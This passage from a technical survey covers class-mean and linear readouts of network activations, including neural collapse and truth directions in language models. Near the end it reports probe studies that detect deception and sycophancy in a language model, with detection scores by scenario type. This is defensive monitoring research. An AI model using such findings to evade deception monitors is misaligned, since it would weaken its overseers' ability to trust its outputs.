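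Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, note that activations in modern networks can exceed a million dimensions, which makes distances less informative. They project each activation onto the most important directions in the layer's weights, group the results into clusters and record which classes each cluster usually contains. They then need to compare a new input only with the clusters, but the method no longer identifies the individual training examples closest to that input.

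## Distance to class means as a network gets deeper

Replacing thousands of stored examples with one mean per class solves the storage problem, but it works only if each class gathers around its mean. Training a classifier pushes the activations in the last hidden layer towards this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three kinds of image network on seven datasets and kept training them after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The activations settled into a pattern the researchers named neural collapse. Variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up at almost the same point. The network's answer also comes to match the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance. Two further properties concern the angles between the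 class means and the weights of the final layer.

Good classification doesn't require neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that another network could draw the same decision boundaries without collapsing. We therefore have to measure whether earlier layers collapse too, and whether the representations of new inputs do.

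### Disagreement between the nearest mean and the network

Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured how often the nearest mean at each layer disagrees with the network's final answer. For $N$ inputs, the mismatch at layer $j$ is

$$\Lambda_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \arg\min_c \lVert h_j(x_i) - \mu_{c,j}\rVert \ne \hat y(x_i) \Big\},$$

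where $\mu_{c,j}$ is the mean activation of class $c$'s training examples at that layer and $\hat y(x_i)$ is the network's answer. They trained ResNets on five image datasets for 350 passes through the data. The table gives the mismatch on test images after each of the network's four main stages and after the final pooling step, along with the network's own test accuracy.

| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pooling | Network accuracy |
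|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.6% | 10.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 26.4% | 21.2% | 16.6% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.9% | 40.8% | 25.6% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 81.0% |
| STL-10 | 59.8% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 69.8% | 58.6% | 37.8% | 5.2% | 53.3% |

Choosing at random would give a mismatch of 90% with ten classes and 99% with a hundred, so even the first stage contains some information about the final answer. The last step, average pooling, has no learned weights and only discards where in the picture each channel responded, yet it cut the mismatch on CIFAR-10 from 10.2% to 0.4%. This surprisingly large drop suggests that much of the disagreement at stage 4 came from position.

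A readout can have a low mismatch with the network and still be inaccurate. On STL-10, another set of photographs from ten classes, the nearest class mean after pooling matched the network's answer for 99.6% of test images, but the network was wrong on 46% of them, so the readout made nearly all the same mistakes.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel also state two conjectures that are stronger than their measurements support. The first is that once a network fits its training data, mismatch never rises from one layer to the next, on training or test data. The test results after training fit this conjecture in 24 of 25 steps, the exception being a rise from 0.11% to 0.13% at the end of the Fashion MNIST network. The second is that mismatch at every layer is lower at the end of training than when the network first fits the training data. On test images it rose in 6 of 30 cases, though never by more than about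 one percentage point. The extra training hardly affected the early layers. At stage 1 the mismatch changed by at most 1.2 points on any dataset, whereas after pooling on CIFAR-100 it fell from 18.8% to 5.2%.

They report the same tendency in BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions, after fine-tuning it on two-way tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. This evidence is weaker because, with two equally common classes, a random readout would agree with the network half the time. On one of the tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the network's test accuracy was only 55% at the end of training.

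Ben-Shaul and Dekel added a penalty on the distance between each activation and its class mean to test whether tighter classes at intermediate layers improve the network itself. Mismatch fell at almost every layer, and final accuracy rose on all five image datasets, by 0.06 to 2.5 points. They tuned the penalty on the test data, so the true gains may be smaller.

### Spread falls early, angles widen throughout

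A nearest-mean readout can improve with depth because the classes tighten or their means move apart. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects separately in a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, each on five image datasets.

For tightness they used

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_B^{+}\,\Sigma_W\right),$$

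where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the $C$ class means, and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse is zero in every direction in which the class means coincide. The measure therefore counts only variation that can change which mean is nearest, and ignores the rest however large it is.

To compare the angles, they subtracted the overall mean from each class mean, then compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest value that all the cosines can share. If $C$ unit vectors all have cosine $q$ with one another, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$. This cannot be negative, so $q$ cannot be lower than $-1/(C-1)$. With ten classes, the limit is −0.11, or an angle of about 96°.

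Within-class variation fell roughly linearly through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles kept widening through the whole network. Mismatch levelled off later than variation did. This fits the error formula for two Gaussians, in which wider gaps keep lowering the error after the spread has stopped shrinking. Mismatch reached zero well before the end of the network on MNIST and house numbers, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100.

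CIFAR-100 differed from the pattern in another way, since within-class variation didn't fall noticeably during training. Parker and colleagues also trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, partly because squared error produces stronger collapse. They measured only training images, which the networks classified without mistakes, so zero mismatch on those images also meant perfect accuracy.

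### Training images collapse more than new ones

Hui and colleagues compared training and test images. They divided the average squared distance of an activation from its class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their overall mean. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero for training images. For test images, it stayed well above zero in every network and dataset they tried. In a few cases, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the training images also kept some spread.

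When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 and stopped each run at the same loss, the spread of test activations fell but the spread of training activations rose.

In the AIhub interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers who worked on a follow-up to the original paper disagree, saying that test data collapse too, but much more slowly. It is hard to tell slow collapse from a floor in a finite training run. Li and colleagues go further than either view and write that inspecting the feature layers of deep networks does not support the collapse hypothesis.

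Whether test collapse is slow or absent, new activations lie further from their class mean than training activations do. If a readout flags inputs that are far from the nearest class mean, a threshold chosen from training activations will therefore flag too many ordinary new inputs.

Collapse can also destroy information that a different readout needs. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that learns only to separate animals from objects, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 split into two groups of five. If the network mapped every image to one of two points, no readout could recover the original ten classes with more than 20% accuracy, because each point would represent five classes. In a similar experiment, they took snapshots of such a network during training and fine-tuned each on the finer classes. Snapshots with more collapse gave lower accuracy. The same concern applies to any label that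 the network wasn't trained to predict, such as whether a statement is true.

When an input has been attacked, its activations can lie close to the mean of a wrong class, so the nearest mean can agree with the network's prediction even though both are wrong. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, made small changes to images that reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to practically zero. When they designed the changes to make the network predict a particular wrong class, the last-layer activations landed almost exactly on that class's mean. At early layers, the nearest mean still gave the true class for a substantial share of the altered images. Similarly, in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, most neighbours at early layers belonged to the true class.

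### When the three readouts agree

Suppose that at some layer all training examples of class A sit at one point and all those of class B at another. The training examples nearest to a new activation then come from whichever point is closer, and the maximum-margin boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the points. Both rules therefore choose the class with the nearer mean, so the nearest-neighbor, maximum-margin and nearest-mean readouts agree on every new input, even one whose activation is not at either point.

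Fisher's discriminant is an exception. The direction of its weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ depends on the shape of the spread, not its size, so shrinking the classes evenly doesn't move its boundary closer to the centroid boundary. In the two-Gaussian example, dividing both variances by ten leaves both boundaries where they were, but the error of class means falls from 26.8% to 2.5% and the fitted optimum's from 13.2% to 0.02%. The two rules then agree on nearly every ordinary input, though a shift in the data can still make them disagree.

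Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, compared all three kinds of readout on a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 with 92.5% accuracy. At the start of the network and after each of its eight blocks, they rescaled the activations and projected them onto the first $d$ principal components, the directions of greatest variance. They then classified the test images by a vote of the ten nearest neighbours, by the nearest class mean, and by a support vector machine, which fits a linear boundary with a wide margin. They repeated this for many values of $d$.

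Up to block 4, the readouts behaved differently as $d$ grew:

| Readout | Up to about 100 components | Beyond about 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbours | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls considerably |
| Nearest class mean | Accuracy rises | No change |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy rises | Accuracy keeps rising |

The definitions of the readouts explain most of this. A component in which all class means coincide adds the same amount to an example's squared distance to every mean, so it can't change which mean is nearest. But it adds noise to the distances between individual examples, which can change which neighbours are closest. The support vector machine can give noisy components little weight and still use small but consistent differences between the classes. With all components included, it was the most accurate readout at every layer.

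From block 5 onwards, the choice of readout hardly mattered, as all three matched the network's own accuracy within the first ten components and stayed there. From block 6, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy, though they held only 20% to 40% of the variance. This is close to what collapse predicts, because ten class means at equal angles spread evenly over nine directions, so two of those directions hold 22% of the variance and three hold 33%.

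Harley and colleagues conclude that the network collapses between blocks 4 and 5, but the location can vary between networks with the same architecture. Ben-Shaul and Dekel also trained a ResNet-18 on the same dataset. At the end of its stage 3, which is block 6, the nearest class mean still gave a different class from the network's output on 25.6% of test images. Their network was less accurate, at 81%, and they didn't rescale the activations before computing distances. Either difference might explain the later agreement. Anyone relying on the nearest mean to match the output has to check the particular network and layer.

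### Distances, dot products and cosines

All of these experiments used Euclidean distance, but one can also compare an activation with a class mean by a dot product or a cosine. Expanding the square shows how they are related:

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h^{\top}\mu_c + \lVert \mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest $h^{\top}\mu_c - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. A plain dot product leaves out $\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, so it favours classes with long means. Dividing each mean by its length removes this advantage, and dividing by the length of $h$ as well gives the cosine.

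In a made-up layer, the mean of class A is at (3, 0) and the mean of class B is at (0, 1). The last two columns show the class each rule assigns to two activations.

| Rule | Score of class $c$ | (1, 0.9) | (1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $h^{\top}\mu_c - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ | B | B |
| Dot product with the mean | $h^{\top}\mu_c$ | A | A |
| Dot product with the unit-length mean | $h^{\top}\mu_c / \lVert\mu_c\rVert$ | A | B |
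| Cosine | $h^{\top}\mu_c / (\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert)$ | A | B |

The last two rules always choose the same class, because the length of $h$ affects all classes equally. But doubling $h$ doubles the dot-product margin and leaves the cosine margin unchanged, so the two margins can rank inputs differently and have different AUROCs.

If all class means have the same length, all four rules choose the same class. Neural collapse makes the lengths equal once the overall mean is subtracted from the activations. With only two classes, the lengths are equal even without collapse, because the two means are exact opposites when measured from the midpoint between them. The choice of rule then affects only the size of the margin.

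### Why the size of a class doesn't explain its errors

Most current large models have not collapsed, so the activations within each class remain considerably spread out. Avidan and colleagues asked how much of this spread a class-means readout can tolerate. They rescaled every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, then took each activation's dot product with the unit-length class means, leaving that activation out of its own class mean.

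The starting point is a model without correlations. Each of $P$ class means has $N$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and each activation is its class mean plus independent noise with standard deviation $R$ in each coordinate. The radius of the class, $R$, is the typical distance of an activation from its class mean, divided by the length of that mean.

The mean has a length of about $\sqrt N$, so an activation's score for its own class is about $\sqrt N + Rz$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. A rival's mean points in a random direction. Along that direction the true mean contributes a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of $R^2$, so the rival's score is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1+R^2$. The readout is right if all $P-1$ rival scores are lower than the true one:

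$$\text{Acc} = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N + Rz}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right)^{P-1}\right].$$

For DINOv3 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, and a test with 1,000 image classes, the formula gives an accuracy above 99% at $R = 10$ and about 30% at $R = 24$. The measured radii lie between 0.4 and 4.3, where the formula predicts almost no errors, but the actual accuracy is 85.5%. Average accuracy falls from 100% to 61% across this narrow range of radii. Even among 89 classes with nearly the same radius, between 1.2 and 1.3, it varies from 61.8% to 99.6%.

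The formula fails because real variation isn't spread evenly over all directions. The rotation experiment described earlier, which raised accuracy to 100%, isolates this cause. Rough arithmetic with the model's average measurements shows why the effect is so large. In units of the true class mean's length, an activation scores 1 on average for its own class and 0.29 for the strongest rival, a gap of 0.71. The two scores have standard deviations of about 0.36 and 0.18, and their difference has one of about 0.40. The gap is therefore only 1.8 standard deviations, which gives an error of nearly 4% from this rival alone. Rotation spreads the same total variation over 4,096 directions. This reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.03, so the gap becomes 25 standard deviations.

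Rotation raised accuracy to at least 99.9% in all twelve networks for which Avidan and colleagues list details, including language models whose accuracy was about 54% before rotation.

Alignment between residuals (the differences between activations and their class means) and class means can help classification. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the residuals without rotating them, accuracy levelled off at 39% instead of falling to the 0.1% expected by chance. At that size the residual alone determines the answer, so it must point towards the true class far more often than towards any particular rival. In 93% of classes, the variation along the class's own mean was larger than along any rival's. These classes had an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 60.1% for the others. When the residuals were rotated, enlarging them reduced accuracy almost exactly as the uncorrelated formula predicts.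 Randomising the directions of the class means as well made hardly any further difference.

### A few rivals decide

Avidan and colleagues then built the alignment into the formula. For an activation of class $k$, let $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_\mu^2$ be the shares of the class's variance that lie along its own mean and along the mean of rival $\mu$. Let $g_\mu$ be the cosine between those two means, and $\rho_\mu$ the correlation between the variation along one and along the other. If the scores are Gaussian, and rival scores are independent of each other once the own-class score is known, then

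$$\text{Acc}_k = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\prod_{\mu}\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-g_\mu)/R + (\sigma_k-\rho_\mu\sigma_\mu)\,z}{\sigma_\mu\sqrt{1-\rho_\mu^2}}\right)\right].$$

Each factor is the probability that one rival class scores lower than the true class. The product only has to include the 20 rivals with the largest $\sigma_\mu$. In DINOv3 7B, accuracy against just six rivals is within three percentage points of accuracy against all 999. The rivals are often similar to the true class, such as jaguars and snow leopards for leopards, but they can also be objects that appear in the same pictures, such as plates for king crabs and stages for flutes.

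Uncorrected, the formula predicts an average accuracy of 73.4% across 36 models of images, sound and text, but the measured average is 67.2%. Real scores have more extreme values than Gaussian ones, and a single extreme rival score can cause an error. Avidan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying $R$ by one factor per model, between 1.06 and 1.34. With this correction, the predicted and measured accuracies of individual classes correlate at about 0.95, with a typical error of six points. Because they fit the factor to the measured accuracies, the theory is a better guide to which classes are hard than to a model's overall accuracy.

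The theory also explains why less spread need not mean a better readout. For language models, the task was to identify the next content word in simple stories from among 320 words, with forms such as "say" and "said" counted as one. Between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% even though the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. Depth separates the two as well. These are three of the last layers of the largest model:

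| Layer | Average radius | Spread along own mean ÷ along strongest rival's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2.40 | 0.99 | 52.1% |
| 61 | 2.20 | 1.01 | 56.6% |
| 64 (last) | 2.10 | 0.75 | 47.0% |

The classes keep getting tighter through the last layer, but over the last three layers the variation within each class points more towards competing classes, and accuracy drops by almost ten percentage points. Classifying by distance to class means worked best one to four layers before the last in the next-word models, and at the last layer in the DINOv3 vision transformers.

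### What a trained readout adds

Class means don't capture the shape of the spread, so a fitted readout should be able to avoid some of these errors. Avidan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin linear classifier on 90% of the activations, computed the class means from the same 90%, and tested both on the rest. The last column gives the correlation between the two readouts' per-class accuracies.

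| Models | Number | Gain in accuracy from training | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | 0.047 | 0.87 |
| Next-word (autoregressive) language | 14 | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Audio | 3 | 0.088 | 0.82 |
| Bidirectional language | 4 | 0.121 | 0.58 |

In vision, the gain differed by training method, which the average doesn't show. In the three networks trained on class labels, the gain was between −0.005 and 0.016, so the class means were about as good as the trained readout. In the twelve trained without class labels, it was between 0.028 and 0.100. Neural collapse would produce this difference, since it arises from training on the labels. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the test used the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet images on which at least two of the three networks trained on labels had been trained, and collapse is strongest on training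 images.

In the bidirectional language models, the trained readout gained 12 points, and different classes were easy for it. Avidan and colleagues don't know what additional structure it uses there.

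## True and false statements in language models

In larger language models, the activations of simple true and false statements separate well along a single direction, although class means and fitted boundaries give different estimates of that direction. There is no obvious reason for the activations to cluster around a "true" mean and a "false" mean, because language models are not trained to sort sentences into true and false ones. Most of the image networks above, by contrast, were trained on the same classes that the readouts were meant to recover.

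Marks and Tegmark used templates to write short statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean in English, and which of two numbers is larger. For each set, they made a counterpart by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and adapted three sets of more varied statements from other researchers, the largest of which has 31,960.

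The negated sets help distinguish truth from plausibility. The log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A readout that measured plausibility would therefore fail on negated statements. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark fitted readouts on text that had no truth value and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

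### Locating the layer and the token

One experiment compared two prompts to decide which activation to read. Each prompt gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one. The unlabelled statement falsely put Chicago in Canada in the first prompt, and the second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" to make it true. Copying one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run showed which activations moved the model's answer towards TRUE.

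The effect was concentrated over the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. The first group probably identifies the city, and the last already encodes the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the latest layer of the middle group, which is layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They read the activation over the full stop because the activation over the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

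### Interference from another feature

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction of truth even on clean data. Suppose a layer represents truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (0.6, 0.8), so that an activation is

$$h = t\,(1, 0) + f\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

Here $t$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $f$ varies between −2 and 2 independently of $t$. The difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But a true statement with $f = -2$ has a first coordinate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a readout that projects onto this direction classifies it as false.

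The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the unrelated feature, so every true statement scores +0.8 along it and every false one scores −0.8. This is the maximum-margin direction, which logistic regression without a penalty approaches on separable data. It separates the true statements from the false ones without error, but it points 37° away from the direction of truth.

The tilt matters if we want to change the activation. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation changes $t$ from −1 to +1 and leaves $f$ unchanged. To raise the fitted readout's score by the gap between classes along its own direction, we have to add (1.28, −0.96). That also raises $t$ by 2, but it lowers $f$ by 1.2, so the fitted readout's direction is worse for changing truth alone, even though the readout is the better classifier.

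The argument depends on $f$ being independent of truth. If $f$ averages +1 in true statements and −1 in false ones, the difference in means becomes (3.2, 1.6), 27° off the truth direction. Balanced data is therefore at least as important for class means as for a fitted boundary.

To classify better while keeping the difference in means as the candidate for the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark add the covariance correction mentioned earlier:

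$$p(h) = \sigma\!\left((\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1} h\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance. This is linear discriminant analysis, the optimal rule for the two Gaussians earlier. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data from two Gaussians with a shared covariance. They apply the correction only to held-out statements from the dataset used for fitting, because $\Sigma$ describes which features interfered in that dataset. In another dataset, different features may vary, and the tilt may then add noise instead of removing it.

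### A tie on new datasets

Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression and difference in means with contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. Contrast-consistent search takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. Marks and Tegmark fitted each readout on one or two datasets and tested it on all the others.

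In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the three methods transferred about equally well. When fitted on "larger" and "smaller" statements about numbers, each was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. In the 7B model, difference in means did worse than the other two. Marks and Tegmark centred the activations and used readouts without a bias, so these results are mainly about the direction and give little evidence of whether a threshold transfers.

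The training data made a clearer difference. Adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones improved transfer, largely because the readouts then also worked on negated translations. The truth readouts were measuring more than plausibility, since readouts fitted on likely and unlikely text did well on affirmative translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some sets where they conflict.

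### Pushing activations along each direction

The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's answers. They added each direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements exactly as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. The test statements were Spanish translations, which none of the readouts had been trained on. Each cell gives the value for logistic regression, then for difference in means.

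| Fitted on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
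| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

For the four true/false training sets, difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the length of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moves the average false statement's score on that readout to the average true statement's score. The vector added along a fitted direction is therefore shorter than the difference in means, unless the two are parallel. In the example above, the lengths are 1.6 and 2, and they can differ by a much larger factor in thousands of dimensions.

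The direction in the last row is the difference in means between likely and unlikely text, none of which was true or false. It still moved false statements towards TRUE by 0.70 and 0.68. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. Whatever the reason, the result shows that moving false statements towards TRUE doesn't establish that a direction represents truth.

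### The direction turns with depth

In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negated versions separate along the same line but in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles in later layers, and they align in layers after that. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "these two names go together", which applies to true affirmative statements and false negated ones. A more abstract feature that separates true from false statements of both kinds becomes prominent later.

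*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested linear readouts of truth at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A readout fitted on affirmative statements about cities separated new true and false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, it worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

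Poulis and colleagues also split the variation related to truth into a part that reverses with negation and a part that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing part accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the reversing part shrank. Earlier researchers had found that truth occupies a two-dimensional space at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard that finding as capturing one point in a transition. For arithmetic, and for statements that require counting cities in a list, truth became readable only at later layers.

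A margin trajectory can be misleading when the readout measures different things at different layers. Suppose we fit a readout on affirmative statements at every layer and apply it to the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Its margin would probably be negative at layers 4 to 10 and positive later. The early margin measures something closer to whether Paris and Australia belong together, so the sign change comes at least partly from a change in what the readout measures. The sign change alone therefore doesn't show that later layers correct an error in the early ones. Fitting on affirmative and negated statements together at each layer, and checking each layer's readout on a third kind of statement, would guard against this mistake.

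Context also rotates the direction that separates true from false statements. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for a true and a false completion, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Across four models, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones. The early result may not mean much, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and truth readouts were usually inaccurate in those layers. In later layers the angle mostly levelled off, but it grew again on some datasets, including one where the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

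Ambiguous labels can also cause a problem only in deeper layers, even though they are equally ambiguous at every layer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two readouts, one fitted on a mixture of cases and one fitted only on cases where the true answer matches the answer the prompt prescribes, which makes the labels ambiguous. In early layers, the two readouts had similar directions, with cosines between 0.77 and 0.99 on most tasks. The directions diverged with depth in all four model families, in one case reaching an angle of about 57°.

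### Do class means transfer better?

Class means transferred better than fitted probes in only some later comparisons, although one might expect them to do so generally because they have no fitted weights that could adapt to quirks of the training data.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four readouts (logistic regression, difference in means, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. If an AUROC above 0.5 counts as success, the readouts failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of readout made a negligible difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. The choice of layer may have mattered more. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing part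 was still as strong as the other part at that layer in the instruction-tuned version, so a later layer might have given better results.

As a control, the four readouts were tested in an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where they had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. All four were fitted on single statements and transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to exam and trivia questions. On the questions, the support vector machine was the most accurate and the best calibrated.

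In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried difference in means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. They chose logistic regression because it transferred best between five kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. But readouts fitted on any one kind were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting answers that the model had changed to please a user. Readouts fitted on all kinds of data together worked well on every kind, so a general direction existed even though fitting on one kind didn't find it.

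Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a readout would transfer from its similarity to one fitted on the new data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the new data. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is simply the correlation between the scores that the two readouts give to the new data. The second readout is nearly perfect on that data, so a readout whose scores agree with it must do well too. Using the formula also requires labels from the new data, and with those one could measure the transfer directly.

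Difference in means has its best result on medical questions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They fitted readouts on the textbook style in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On the other styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for difference in means. On clinical notes, the style that caused the largest drop, difference in means had an AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression.

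Mishra and colleagues say the penalty on the weights in logistic regression tied it too closely to the textbook style, but a penalty that was too weak seems the likelier cause. Under a very strong penalty, the weights stay tiny and every example pulls on them with the same force. If the classes are equally common, the sum of those pulls points along the difference in means. Tiwari and colleagues found that training accuracy for a truth readout on Gemma-2-9B stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty, but the strongest penalty kept only about four of the 30 component features that had the largest weights without one.

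Changing the source of the questions hurt performance more than changing their style. The logistic readout's AUROC fell by 0.12 on one new collection of medical questions and by 0.21 on another. Rewriting questions from the second collection in the format of the first didn't help, as the AUROC was 0.561 before and 0.559 after. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way that collection's authors wrote its wrong answers.

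Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then tried to read from the activations whether each program would pass its tests. They used logistic regression and a second method, related to difference in means, that pairs a passing program with a failing one for the same problem and takes the main direction of the differences. They fitted both methods on one programming language or benchmark and tested them on another. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks).

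| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Programming language | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Puzzles to practical tasks | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Practical tasks to puzzles | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Programming language | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Puzzles to practical tasks | 0.575 | 0.618 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Practical tasks to puzzles | 0.690 | 0.676 |

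Each method had the best score three times. On Qwen3-Coder, when the language changed, logistic regression fell by 0.088 from 0.878 and paired differences fell by only 0.009 from 0.807, which left the two almost level. Much of what transferred was information about which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method's AUROC after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64.

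Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression and difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for detecting deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They either averaged the scores of the relevant tokens or used only the last token's score. On new kinds of deception, averaged logistic regression had the highest AUROC, 0.722, compared with 0.696 for the best version of difference in means. On real conversations with high or low stakes, averaged logistic regression scored 0.774 and averaged difference in means 0.737. For sycophancy about arithmetic, difference in means on the last token scored highest, at 0.879.

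The pooled result for deception hides a large difference between types of scenario. On scenarios where only the system prompt made an answer deceptive, as in the training data, difference in means reached 0.992. On role-play scenarios where the answer itself was a lie, the best readout, logistic regression, reached 0.706. The result for sycophancy also reflects the data. Sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers where difference in means performed best, so logistic regression may have been at a slight disadvantage.

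### Readable information and used information

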